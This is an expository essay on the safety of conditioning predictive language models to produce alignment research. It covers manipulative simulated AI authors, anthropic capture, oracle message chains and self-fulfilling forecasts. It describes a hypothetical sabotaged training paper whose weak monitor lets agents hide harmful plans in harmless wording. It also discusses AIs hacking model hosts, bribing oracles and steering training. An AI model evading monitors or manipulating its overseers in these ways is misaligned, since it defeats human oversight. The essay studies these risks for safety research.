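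A natural world is one without a manipulative AI, but it may contain many AI systems that do honest work. In early 2025, it would have been very improbable for several famous conjectures to be resolved within a few months, but by late 2026 this had happened. As useful AI systems spread, x rises for many kinds of research, and the same condition becomes weaker evidence of manipulation. The evidence that AI systems write the best proofs therefore supports the first inference in the two-part argument but, at least for mathematics, weakens the second. The second inference may weaken less for alignment research, because whether AI systems can do honest work on alignment depends partly on whether anyone has aligned them.

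### An AI that arises along the way

A prediction that covers a long period carries a separate risk. Even if no manipulative AI exists at the start, somebody in the predicted world may build one before the requested document appears. Lucassen and Hubinger give the example of a weak condition followed by a thousand years of predicted history. They think the people in that world would most likely fail to solve alignment and at some point build a misaligned AI, which would then control the answer. The same prediction over ten years might be fine.

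To see how the two risks combine, suppose the model gives a manipulative AI a 1 percent chance of arising each year. A copy of the Alignment Forum from five years in the future then has about a 5 percent chance of coming from a world with such an AI, even though the request adds almost no other condition. For a text from 2050, the chance is about 21 percent, even if the text is certain to exist by then. If the text would appear in only one natural world in ten, the odds of manipulation increase tenfold, and the probability rises from 21 to about 73 percent.

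Hubinger and colleagues make the same point without numbers. The further ahead the prediction goes, the less improbable the requested text has to be before the model predicts a deceptive AI as its author. Asking for research from a later date helps only if the natural chance of a solution grows faster than the chance that somebody has built a manipulative AI, and nobody has good estimates of either.

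### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

People who have a plan for solving alignment could carry it out, or they could use a predictor to see what research it would produce. A plan that is unlikely to work is risky to carry out, but it is also dangerous to condition the predictor on. Lucassen and Hubinger work out when prediction is still the better choice.

Let n be the probability that a predicted world is natural before the askers add any condition, and c the probability that the plan succeeds in a natural world. They then make the plan's success the condition. The natural worlds in which it succeeds have a combined probability of nc. The manipulative worlds, whose combined probability is 1 − n, all show success because the AI arranges it. The chance that the prediction comes from a natural world is therefore:

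nc / (nc + 1 − n)

If every natural prediction delivers a working solution and every manipulative one is fatal, the askers' chance of success is also nc / (nc + 1 − n). Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c, so prediction is better when nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c. Dividing both sides by c and rearranging gives c < 2 − 1/n.

With n = 0.9, the break-even point is about 0.89. Using prediction instead of carrying out a plan raises a 50 percent chance of success to 82 percent, and a 10 percent chance to 47 percent. It lowers a 95 percent chance to just under 90 percent, so carrying out the plan is better in that case. The break-even point falls quickly as n does. It is 0.33 at n = 0.6 and zero at n = 0.5, where prediction never helps.

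In 2022 Lucassen and Hubinger thought n was probably high and the available plans poor, so prediction was likely the better choice. They said this could change if somebody came up with a really good plan, or if developers had to include training text so recent that n fell below 0.5. Text from 2026, with its many reports of powerful AI systems, is the kind they had in mind, but nobody has measured its effect on n.

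The comparison assumes that the askers' own world is natural. Lucassen and Hubinger justify this by arguing that otherwise the askers have already lost and their choice makes no difference. The comparison also assumes, more questionably, that a natural world always produces a working solution. The askers can only condition on people seeming to have succeeded, and people make mistakes. If only a share s of the natural predictions contain research that works, the break-even point falls to s + 1 − 1/n. With n = 0.9 and s = 0.5, it drops from 0.89 to 0.39, so prediction is better only for plans that would probably fail.

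The formula also treats all failures as equal. A failed research programme usually leaves people free to try something else, but they may not get another chance after building a system to a manipulative AI's design. Anyone who gives weight to that difference should demand a larger advantage before choosing prediction. (People can also split a plan, predicting some steps and carrying out others, which changes the arithmetic.)

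### If the AI has to guess the condition

Rereading the post, Adam Jermyn noticed how much depends on the assumption that a manipulative AI can anticipate the condition. If the AI has to guess the condition, and guesses right with probability p, the condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by p/x instead of 1/x. When p is smaller than x, the condition is evidence against a manipulative AI.

In a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn proposed that the askers make their condition hard to guess. They could list ten conditions that would work equally well and pick one at random. Even if the AI worked out all ten, it could do no better than prepare for one, so p would be at most 0.1. Perhaps any of a thousand weather patterns would push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction, and the askers could choose among those.

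James Lucassen replied with a small example. If a helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 4. If the askers instead choose at random among four such events, only one of which can happen, the AI guesses their choice a quarter of the time. This matches the event's natural probability, so the odds of manipulation don't change. But the askers gain nothing from the condition, because the four events cover every possibility and one of them would have happened anyway.

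Suppose instead that each of the four events has a natural probability of 1/8. Choosing one at random gives p = 1/4 and x = 1/8, which doubles the odds of manipulation. But the askers could have used the vaguer condition that any one of the four happens, which has a natural probability of 4 × 1/8 = 1/2 and also doubles the odds. The random choice therefore works exactly as well as the vaguer condition. The same holds for any number of equally likely events that exclude one another. If the events can happen together, the askers do worse, since the AI might bring about all of them instead of guessing which one was chosen.

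Jermyn accepted this and concluded that people should use the least specific condition that serves their purpose. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising, because it might still bring a benefit without a drawback in more complicated cases.

The reply shows that the askers gain nothing by drawing lots, but not that p is close to 1. No other number in the argument is both as influential and as hard to estimate as p. A manipulative AI might fail to foresee a request, lack the power to fake the evidence or have no interest in doing so. Hubinger and colleagues accept that not every malign superintelligence would care about fooling people who query a predictor, and they note that the floor falls in proportion to p. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and p = 1/100, the floor is about 1 in 100,000. A condition with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 then carries a risk of about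 1 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would carry if p were 1.

But p may be fairly high for the request that people most want to make. A published and widely endorsed solution to alignment is the obvious thing to ask for, and researchers have discussed such requests openly for years. A manipulative AI would not have to guess the exact wording of a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues write that it only has to publish alignment work that would manipulate people if a predictor showed it to them.

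Lucassen and Hubinger also leave open whether friendly AI systems might do the same. If the model treated a friendly AI as equally likely to exist and equally able to arrange the observations, the 99 percent in the table's last row would drop to about 50 percent, which would still be far too high for anyone planning to build what the text described.

### Whose probabilities count

All these probabilities are the model's. The people asking may be sure that no manipulative AI exists yet, and may be right, but the prediction depends on what the model can rule out from its training text.

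The same goes for x. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war, which askers might include in a condition because it would set back the development of AI. The askers may think such a war is quite possible. But if the model predicts international politics better than they do and assigns war a very low probability, the condition may be below the floor without their realising it. Suppose they put the natural probability at 1 in 10 and the model puts it at 1 in 10,000. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, they expect a risk of 1 percent, but the model's more accurate estimate raises it to 91 percent.

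Hubinger and colleagues think people should be able to avoid this mistake in requests about the future by first getting the model's own probabilities for the events in the condition. They expect this to be much harder for a counterfactual present. Someone can ask how likely a war is next year, but there is no equally natural way to ask how likely today was to turn out differently. Finding out the probability the model gives to a manipulative AI is harder still. Lucassen and Hubinger list as an open question whether anyone can test that safely.

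### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting the future is probably safe if misaligned AI is unlikely to appear in it, but then people have less need of the help. When misaligned AI is likely and people do need the help, the prediction will probably contain that AI's work. Unless someone can break this link between needing help and the danger of asking for it, they write, conditioning a predictor does nothing to reduce the overall risk from AI.

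The objection is strongest when the prediction reaches as far ahead as the danger itself, and weaker for shorter predictions. In the comparison of predicting and acting, with n = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the askers' world will probably fail if left to itself, yet prediction raises their chance of success from 10 to 47 percent. This is possible because a predicted world has to be free of manipulative AI only until someone writes down the research. A world heading for disaster in fifteen years may have five safe years first, and a predictor could report the work of those five years today. But such a short prediction can't supply research that would take people much longer than five years.

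Hubinger and colleagues reply that people can describe a predicted world that is better than the real one, in which AI companies coordinate more closely, test their systems more thoroughly and share the results more openly than anyone expects in reality. Each improvement makes the condition less likely, which brings it closer to the floor. If the floor is low enough, people may be able to specify many improvements before reaching it, and the research would come from a world with better prospects than ours.

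They also accept a limit on what anyone can safely request. Research that no conceivable human society could produce is almost certain to have an AI author, however carefully people word the condition. At best, the method can reach the max-human level, which is the most that a group of very able people could do in good conditions over a few years. For the method to reduce the overall risk, research at that level has to make a difference that ordinary researchers' work would not.

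## How a simulated author's goals could reach the people who asked

If a predictor infers that a misaligned AI wrote the requested research, it outputs what that AI would probably have written. The predictor needs no goals of its own. For example, a model that accurately continues a swindler's letter produces a convincing scam, and a reader who follows the letter's instructions loses money even though the swindler never existed.

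### A training method with a flaw in it

Suppose someone asks a predictive model for a 2035 paper on how to train AI research agents that people can safely leave unsupervised. The model estimates that the author is an AI that wants its successors to escape human control. In the predicted paper, a second model, the monitor, reads an agent's written plans and lowers the agent's reward whenever a plan looks harmful. After a few weeks of training, the monitor flags almost no plans, and the paper presents this as its main result.

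The flaw is that an agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up its harmful plans or by describing them in harmless words, and the monitor can't tell which it has done. An honest researcher could overlook this, but a misaligned author would deliberately choose a monitor slightly too weak for the job, then use it to test the finished agent. People who repeat the experiment here get the paper's result, because it is real. They then train a larger agent with the same method, and that agent acts on goals nobody has checked.

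Giving the new agent the author's particular goals would take much more information. The author might include several thousand example answers in the paper for the first stage of training, chosen so that a model trained on them would pick up the author's preferences. For this to work, the predictor would have to reproduce the hidden pattern in the examples as well as their style. The flaw in the monitoring is a simple idea, so a much less accurate prediction would still include it.

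A text can also do harm before anyone builds what it describes, for example by persuading readers to do something else or by containing code that they run. Hubinger and colleagues mention that the model might predict an AI that would try to hack the computers running the model.

### Why an AI would care about readers in another world

The AI that writes the flawed paper may have no interest in the askers. It could publish the paper in the predicted 2035 to mislead the people around it into building successors it approves of. The predictor would reproduce the paper for the askers regardless of who the intended readers were, so this local motive is enough to make the paper dangerous. But the odds rule in its simplest form also assumes that the AI brings about whatever observations the askers choose, and the AI has a reason to do that only if it cares about the askers' world.

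A simulated author might care about the outer world because it suspects that it exists only inside a prediction. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose describes a simulated agent with preferences about that world, much as a person who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously might care about "base reality". The agent behaves well until someone asks for an alignment solution or an AI design, then acts on its preferences. It could recognise that moment by looking for facts that are easy to check and hard to fake. For example, if the factors of a certain very large number appear in its surroundings, the data probably come from a real world in which somebody has found them.

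An improbable condition gives a simulated author more reason to suspect that it is being simulated. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, people run a company by having a model simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize that someone is using his answers to run a company, and he might conclude that he is in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how he would react. The belief alone is harmless, since some real people hold it too. It becomes a problem if simulated people have evidence that real people lack and start trying to influence the world outside. The model might prevent this by simulating people who can't notice inconsistencies, but that could make its predictions less accurate.

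Jose also considers an agent that tries to change the model itself while it is still learning. An agent that wanted more toxic text in the real world could make its simulated world less toxic. The model would then predict toxic text badly, and training would correct this by making the model more toxic. Jose calls this example very simplistic and notes that training might instead remove the agent causing the errors.

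Simulated agents may not act on such suspicions. Jose points out that people often discuss the simulation hypothesis but rarely let it influence what they do. However, Jose thinks simulated agents could have stronger evidence than we do that they are in a simulation. Jose finds it hard to say how likely they are to act on it, but would not bet against it.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation could even make an AI more cooperative. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that such an AI has a reason to serve what it believes are its simulators' goals, because they could turn it off. So an AI that suspected the askers of simulating it might give them sound research. But the threat only works on an AI that expects to keep running otherwise, and a simulation used to predict a single paper stops once the paper is complete.

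### Acting for a world where one does not exist

An AI could also try to influence a world in which it doesn't exist, even if it is sure that its own world is real. The standard example of this reasoning is the thought experiment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. In the short version on LessWrong, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after tails.

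In Nesov's version, you learn of the game only after the coin has come up tails, so you can't commit to paying beforehand. You will also never meet Omega again, so paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, a person disposed to pay can expect ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a person disposed to refuse can expect nothing.

Theories of rational choice differ on this case. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry, an agent should not pay under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that a choice causes, or under evidential decision theory, which considers what a choice is evidence for. The agent should pay under updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that does best across both outcomes of the toss.

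For an AI in a predicted world, publishing a manipulative paper is like handing over the $100. The loss falls in the AI's own world, and any benefit comes in the askers' world. The language model plays Omega's role, because the text the askers receive depends on what the model predicts the AI would publish.

The reasoning doesn't require a perfect predictor, and a language model is far from one. With Nesov's sums, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance that Omega pays out by more than one percentage point. An AI that could gain influence over a second world just by writing a paper might accept much worse odds. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not have this motive. It could still act if it thought it might be the simulated copy, because its choice would then directly cause the text that the askers read.

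### The 2019 exchange about messages from a future AI

Entrants in Armstrong's 2019 oracle contest discussed a version of this problem in the comments. A user called cousin_it suggested asking a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody sees, to predict a message from its users to their past selves. If the answer stayed hidden, the users would spend a week seeing what happened and then write the most useful message they could. It might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

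The same user warned against using a series of oracles to relay messages from further ahead. If the world in which the oracles stayed silent eventually produced an unfriendly AI, that AI could send a message back along the chain. Suppose a new oracle answers every day and each one predicts two days ahead. In the world where Wednesday's answer stays hidden, an unfriendly AI takes over on Thursday, so Wednesday's oracle predicts a message from that AI. If people read the message on Wednesday and it persuades them to run the AI at once, the AI now exists on Wednesday, within range of Tuesday's oracle, and can send a message back to Tuesday. If this repeats, an AI from decades ahead could reach the present.

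The AI can also bribe an oracle that optimizes for a high score. It can make the oracle's forecast come true, or simply give the oracle the maximum reward, in return for a forecast that leads people to build the AI sooner. The design by Armstrong and O'Rourke doesn't prevent this, because the AI offers the reward in exactly the cases where the answer stays hidden. The AI can't bribe a language model trained only on existing text this way, but it can still write the text that the model predicts.

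cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use any oracle that can return long answers, since such oracles would make an unfriendly AI more likely and bring it about sooner. Using only short-range oracles whose ranges never overlapped would help, but it would take worldwide coordination. Wei Dai, who credited Chris Leong with a similar point, made two replies. The first was that the AI would have to be the kind that pays in counterfactual mugging, since it would bear a cost in its own world to take over one where the answer had not been hidden. Wei Dai also found the conclusion too categorical. Depending on the probabilities, such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

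Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* awards cousin_it $150 for finding the "bucket chain" flaw and gives Wei Dai the prize for the best questions to ask a counterfactual oracle.

Two participants later arrived at a rule that breaks the chain. Whenever the answer from an oracle that predicts N days ahead is hidden, nobody uses any oracle for the next N days. The predicted world then contains no later oracle to pass a message on, though an AI that arises within those N days can still send a message back one step. Another entrant estimated the remaining risk, concluding that reading one sampled message carries about the same chance of disaster as living through the period it comes from. That estimate holds for a plain forecast, but conditioning the forecast on something improbable would raise the risk.

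A similar chain could form with language models. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor may predict other predictors, which predict others, until the last one predicts a future AI agent. Someone who asks for research from 2031 might get a text that researchers in 2031 had obtained by asking their own model for research from 2036.

One commenter described a loop that needs no future AI to start it. One oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Suppose both forecasts encode the same unfriendly AI. In the crop oracle's simulated world, the stock forecast brings the AI into existence, and the AI controls the harvest so that the yields encode a copy of it. The same happens with the oracles' roles reversed, so each forecast is correct for the world it describes. But two ordinary forecasts would be just as consistent, and the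 example doesn't explain why the oracles would produce the strange pair instead.

### Whether a weaker model can imitate a stronger mind

A model that simulates a far more intelligent author is still limited by its own skill, so it can't produce a manipulation beyond its abilities. Similarly, anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion, so a weaker player must get some of the predictions wrong.

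A weak model can still imitate a strong author's intentions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher imitating a malign superintelligence, and they add that even a model's best guess at such an AI's output could be quite dangerous.

The comparison doesn't show how much harm a poor imitation could do. A saboteur of human ability has to get a flaw past reviewers who are just as able. The reviewers can spend months on the paper, run experiments and consult one another, while the predicted author has a single document and no chance to adapt. Hubinger and colleagues don't explain how the work of such imitators, even hundreds of them, would get past review, and they offer no experiment or estimate. For most of their analysis they go further and assume that looking at a text the model attributes to a malign superintelligence is always fatal. This is a cautious assumption to plan with,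 but the human comparison doesn't support it, because people regularly read the work of clever and hostile humans without disaster.

Sabotage is easier than honest research in one way, because a harmful paper needs only one flaw that nobody notices, while a sound method has to be right in every part that matters. A competent researcher could think of the flaw in the monitoring example, so a model might be able to predict the harmful paper before it could predict a working solution. A superintelligent author would know which flaw would escape notice, but a weaker model can only guess, and if it guesses badly, the paper may contain an error that any reviewer would catch. Including favourable reviews in the condition makes such an error less likely, because it steers the model towards flaws that it expects reviewers to miss.

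A model that can't predict a superintelligence's best manipulation can't predict its best alignment research, so people who rely on the model's weakness for protection also have to expect less useful research from it. This protection will shrink as models improve.

### When the model thinks its data come from a simulation

A misaligned AI could influence the prediction without being in the predicted world if the model inferred that such an AI was running that world as a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own situation from the fact that one is there to observe it. The model infers that its training data came from a simulation and predicts what whoever runs the simulation will show it next. In their example of a bad prediction, the people or systems running the simulation suddenly alter the world.

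This would give the AI much more power than the author of a paper has, because it could affect any prediction, including one unrelated to alignment. To do this, it might run many simulations of the model's situation. Suppose it ran 999 copies of the data collection, all indistinguishable from the real one. A model that considered itself equally likely to be learning from any of the 1,000 would be 99.9 percent sure it was in a simulation. But a model might not reason this way, and the AI would have to know the training data very precisely to make the copies.

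Hubinger and colleagues see two ways for a model to reach this belief. It may give the simulation a high probability from the start, and so could hold the belief whatever the condition. Or an improbable condition may raise that probability. If the askers supply a lucky result from a true random number generator, the model may infer a simulation, because someone running one could easily arrange that result. The odds of a simulation then rise in the same way as the odds of a manipulative AI inside the predicted world.

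### Why very general predictors may favour manipulators

A related argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It uses every computer program that would have produced the data so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then predicts the next piece of data by combining the programs' predictions according to these weights.

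One of these programs might describe our universe and where in it the data come from. Another might describe a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that somebody relies on this predictor. They copy the data so far exactly, then continue it in whatever way suits them. Until their output deviates from the real data, no test on past data can tell the two programs apart.

The manipulators' program may be shorter than the honest one. An honest program has to specify which of the many data streams in a large universe is the right one, and that takes many bits. The manipulators have already singled out the stream they want to copy, so their program may need fewer. If it were 20 bits shorter overall, it would get about a million (2²⁰) times the weight.

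Some critics doubt that the manipulators could get a message through, because the manipulators need to know what the predictor will do, and the prediction depends on what they do. One commenter compared this to rock-paper-scissors, where the only stable strategy is to play at random, and suspected that the message would be little more than random noise. Another replied that this was a special case. If the manipulators have 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two of them are consistent with the prediction, the prediction still conveys 99 bits of information. Neither had a formal model, and the first commenter expected a working one to need implausibly strong assumptions.

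Treutlein thinks the manipulators' advantage may be smaller with language models. A program for Solomonoff induction has to match one stream of data, but a language model has to continue any prompt, so singling out one observer's data helps much less. The manipulative explanation may then need as many bits as the honest one.

Treutlein also hopes that modelling human writing will give a model a human-like picture of the world, since this may be simpler and faster than a more accurate one. But a human-like picture with a few added agents trying to escape a simulation would be almost as simple. Predicting a text also sometimes requires more knowledge of the world than writing it does. A journalist usually has several sources about an event, while a model given only the headline has to infer what happened.

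Jose gives a different reason for optimism. A real model builds up its picture of the world gradually, rather than comparing every possible program at once. It has to keep predicting well throughout, which makes it hard to move from an ordinary picture to one with a malign simulator. These are all informal arguments about what training tends to favour, and they suggest that anthropic capture is less likely but don't rule it out.

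### A fixed idea of the camera

Hubinger and colleagues propose to prevent anthropic capture by giving the model a fixed, physical concept of its camera, the process that collects its data. The model might be uncertain about some details of that process, but its hypotheses would include only physical processes that exist in the world today. A simulated process would be a different camera, so the model would never predict that camera's output. A model that instead treats the source of its data as one more unknown, as Solomonoff induction does, may count a simulation among the possible sources.

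Hubinger and colleagues don't know how to make sure that training produces the first kind of model. Since tracking possible simulations doesn't improve performance in training, a model might never represent them. But if it learns a very general way of searching for explanations, the search will include simulations anyway. A model could also consider the possibility and ignore it on principle, as some people refuse to give in to blackmail. That would probably require training something more like an agent, which the approach was meant to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people would probably need to inspect the model's internal workings to be confident that the problem was solved.

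Choosing the condition carefully helps less here than it does against an AI inside the predicted world, because anything the askers include could also happen in a simulation. The askers can keep the condition likely enough not to arouse suspicion, but then they have less control over what kind of world the model predicts. Asking about the past can lower the probability that a powerful AI already exists in the predicted world, but not the probability that the whole world is simulated.

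Giving the model a fixed idea of its camera, meaning whatever collects its data, would not protect anyone from the flawed training paper. An AI that publishes its work on the ordinary web puts it where the real camera will record it, so a model that knew exactly where its data come from would still predict the paper.

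## Describing worlds where powerful AI is absent or aligned

If a predictor is likely to infer a misaligned AI author, users can try to describe a world where no such author exists. For example, they can condition on events that would stop people from building powerful AI, which leaves humans as the most likely authors. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this can't reduce the probability of an AI author to zero, because users can supply only observations, and an AI could be behind any of them. But it can make human authors relatively more likely. Users can ask what researchers would write after a catastrophe without wanting one to happen.

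### Events that would hold AI back

Jermyn's mildest suggestion is to condition the model on a world where the United States bans the export of AI chip designs. Most of these chips are designed there and made abroad, so a ban would delay production, but only by the few years needed to build new factories in the US. Jermyn expects a model to find this fairly plausible, given the country's long history of misguided protectionism.

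Hubinger and colleagues list harsher events. A natural disaster could destroy the chip factories, which might stop production for longer than a ban would but would leave chips already in data centres working. The same is true of a breakdown in trade or a steep rise in the price of computing. A catastrophic solar flare might also disable existing computers, including the researchers' own. An AI winter, when funding and interest in the field fall sharply, has happened before, so another wouldn't be strange. But it destroys nothing, and a single company that carried on could still build a powerful system.

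Hubinger and colleagues also consider an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work, which could allow decades of further research. They call nuclear war "not that unlikely", but the relevant probability is the model's own estimate, and requiring the researchers to survive makes the condition less likely than nuclear war alone. The survivors would probably also get less done each year than researchers do now.

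Jermyn's most ambitious condition is a religion that teaches that only the products of human work have dignity. If it became prominent enough, people might turn from AI research to something like exploring space, and alignment researchers could have thousands of years to do their work. Jermyn calls such a religion unlikely but not implausible.

None of these proposals comes with probabilities, so any calculation has to use invented ones. Suppose again that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a manipulative AI already exists and a 1 percent chance each year that one arises. Suppose also that we condition the model on reports of an event that stops AI development completely until the requested research appears. This removes the yearly risk, but it multiplies the odds that a manipulative AI existed from the start, since that AI could have faked the reports.

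| Natural probability of the condition | Risk for research 5 years ahead | Risk for research 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 5% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The condition is worthwhile down to a natural probability of about 1 in 50 for research five years ahead, and about 1 in 220 for research twenty years ahead. A nuclear war might therefore be a reasonable condition when asking for research from the distant future, but a bad one when asking for research from the near future. The last row is the probability floor, where no amount of extra time makes up for the risk.

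Most of the events would only delay AI. If the export ban has a natural probability of 1 in 5 and removes three of the five years of risk, it cuts the total risk from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent. If the model instead assigns the ban a probability of 1 in 100, the total risk rises to about 11 percent.

Askers can make a condition more probable by leaving out the cause of the event it describes. Suppose five different events could halt chip production, each with a probability of 1 in 500, and no two are likely to happen together. News that production has halted, with no cause given, then has a natural probability of about 1 in 100, and the model can fill in whichever cause it predicts is most likely. This follows the earlier advice to use the broadest condition that is sufficient.

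Even a solar flare, which no AI could cause, doesn't escape the floor, because an AI could fake the reports of it.

### Making AI unlikely before changing society

The religion could allow far more time for research than the disasters, but it requires a large change in what people value. Jermyn warns that if the people asking the model start with many unlikely and related changes of this kind, the most likely explanation is a deceptive AI manipulating everyone. In Jermyn's plan, therefore, some event first makes AI very unlikely for a while, then society changes so that people no longer want to build it, and the long research programme begins only after that.

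To see why the order matters, suppose the religion takes twenty years to spread and has a natural probability of 1 in 20. If AI development continues during those years, there is about an 18 percent chance that a manipulative AI arises in time to engineer the change. Conditioning on the religion multiplies the odds of manipulation by 20, which raises its probability to about 82 percent. Now suppose a halt in chip production comes first, with a natural probability of 1 in 10, and prevents any new AI during the twenty years. Then only an AI that existed at the start could be responsible, and the probability of manipulation is about 17 percent.

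For a perfect predictor, what matters is the order of events in the predicted history, not the order in which the prompt mentions them. Even a good order doesn't remove the floor. If the religion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising naturally, the probability of manipulation would be about 91 percent even with the halt in place.

Jermyn suggests finding the second stage by exploration. The askers would start with very mild conditions, perhaps moving the prediction forward one month at a time, and look for a likely and entirely human path away from AI. Small steps don't make a large change more probable. If each of twelve monthly changes has an even chance of happening, the chance of all twelve is still 1 in 4,096. But by taking small steps, the askers may discover an easier path than any they would have thought of.

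A commenter doubted that anyone would have a model able to predict a thousand years of alternative history before somebody built a dangerous AI. Jermyn wasn't confident either, but hoped that a model good at predicting short stretches could predict long ones with more computing power.

### Would a world that outlaws simulation be natural?

People who spend centuries on alignment will probably want to ask predictive models for help, just like the people prompting the model. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* raised this about Jermyn's imagined world in which governments ban machine-learning research from 2000. The commenter wrote that the researchers there are altered copies of us, so they would want to run simulations too, and that forbidding it might lead to strange behaviour.

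Jermyn agreed that the behaviour would be strange but didn't see a problem. Jermyn guessed that the most likely world to outlaw simulations is one with a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which wouldn't necessarily stop its people from solving alignment.

The commenter thought a hidden AI was more likely than this "Butlerian" religion, named after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In that scenario, a deceptive AI took over a few years earlier and now puts the world through "weird dances" so that we will simulate the AI and copy it into our world. The commenter appealed to the argument about Solomonoff induction that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out, but also gave a simpler reason. We assume that our present is safe, but a future that gets little of its probability from that present will tend to get more from other pasts, some of them dangerous.

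Jermyn replied that there is no reason to expect a model trained on a vast amount of data about the world to favour short descriptions the way the Solomonoff prior does. Jermyn then asked why an AI that arranges strange behaviour should be more likely than humans who happen to behave strangely, but nobody answered.

Jermyn's reply addresses the Solomonoff argument but not the simpler one, which restates the odds rule and holds for any predictor that gives hidden AIs some probability. Whether the simpler argument makes this particular world dangerous depends on how likely people are to ban simulation for their own reasons and how likely a hidden AI is to arrange such a ban. Neither side estimated these probabilities. The second is high only if the AI expects someone to ask for a world with a ban. People have banned many technologies out of fear or faith, so a human ban may be far more likely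 than one arranged by a hidden AI, but that may not be true of a ban that lasts two thousand years.

Jermyn later raised much the same worry as the commenter. If the only condition is that researchers never consult predictive models, the model may infer that a deceptive AI is preventing them. Jermyn preferred to condition on an early disaster or policy change that keeps the model out of use, such as a worldwide chip shortage, because this makes other powerful AIs less likely too. Jermyn still found this solution unsatisfactory.

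### Asking for aligned authors

The opposite remedy is to accept that an AI will write the research and try to make that AI aligned. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on a world where all the major laboratories have adopted a method that the askers trust. Their examples include imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model, and whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Work far beyond human ability would then come from systems that people had built comparatively safely.

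Hubinger and colleagues object that the askers have to know a good alignment method before they can specify it, and that if they know one, they could build the aligned AI themselves instead of asking a predictor what would happen if they did.

They again answer the second objection by saying that the predicted world can be better coordinated and more careful than the real one. Suppose the AI that writes the research has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned by default, and that careful use of the method cuts this to 10 percent. If the model assigns such careful use a natural probability of 1 in 10, conditioning on it raises the chance that a manipulative AI existed from the start to about 1 percent. The total risk still falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. But this assumes that the method works, because the askers can specify only that every laboratory uses it, while the resulting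 AI depends on what the model predicts the method will produce.

They also partly answer the first objection. The askers could include announcements from AI developers that certain techniques lead to alignment, with only a superficial description of the techniques. This helps if the model already assigns a substantial probability to the techniques working. Suppose developers would announce success in 90 percent of the worlds where the techniques work and in 30 percent of those where they don't. A model that initially gave the techniques a 50 percent chance of working would move to 75 percent after the announcement. A model that started at 1 percent would reach only 3 percent, and nearly all its predictions would treat the announcement as an error or a deception.

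Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, as a main strategy, this remedy depends on having a very good idea of how to align powerful agents, which they don't think anyone has. They think it is more useful as a backup. People who try to exclude AI from the world they describe can add that, if anyone did build a powerful system, the consensus would be to use some relatively safe method. If the exclusion fails, the remaining AI is then more likely to be aligned. This could be especially useful when a model predicts a second predictor that is itself predicting a third, because it gives the people prompting the model some influence over the AI at the end of the chain.

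### Predictions that bring themselves about

Predictive models in the predicted world cause a problem even if nobody there has built a misaligned AI. If researchers in 2031 ask this same model for a paper and publish whatever it returns, almost any paper it writes will be a correct prediction. Something other than accuracy must then determine which paper it writes.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives a simpler example. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 discourages them and so becomes correct, while a forecast of 0.9 becomes correct by making them enthusiastic. A forecast of 0.8 also comes true, but only precariously. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point because it equals what the forecaster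 believes once the forecast is public.

A forecaster trained to score well has reason to prefer some fixed points to others. Under squared error, a fixed point p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The forecaster would therefore avoid 0.8, and the startup's chance of success would depend on how the forecaster broke the tie between the other two. A dishonest forecast might score better still. If forecasting certain success raised the real chance to 0.95, the expected penalty would be only 0.05. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that the best-scoring forecasts are typically not fixed points.

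A language model is trained to predict text that already exists, so its predictions do not affect that text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gives it no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. Its behaviour when its predictions do have influence therefore depends on how it generalises. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that a model trained only on historical data could begin to choose predictions for their effects once it has information that they have influence. As a remedy, the paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, so that making the world more predictable gives no predictor an advantage if it helps them all equally.

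*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* distinguishes two ways a model might respond. It might draw on how people usually react to such predictions, and perhaps keep only the predictions that would come true. This is fairly safe because the results stay close to ordinary events. The model might instead solve directly for a fixed point, which could be something people would almost never do on their own. Preliminary tests suggested that GPT-3 did the first, but they are weak evidence about much stronger models.

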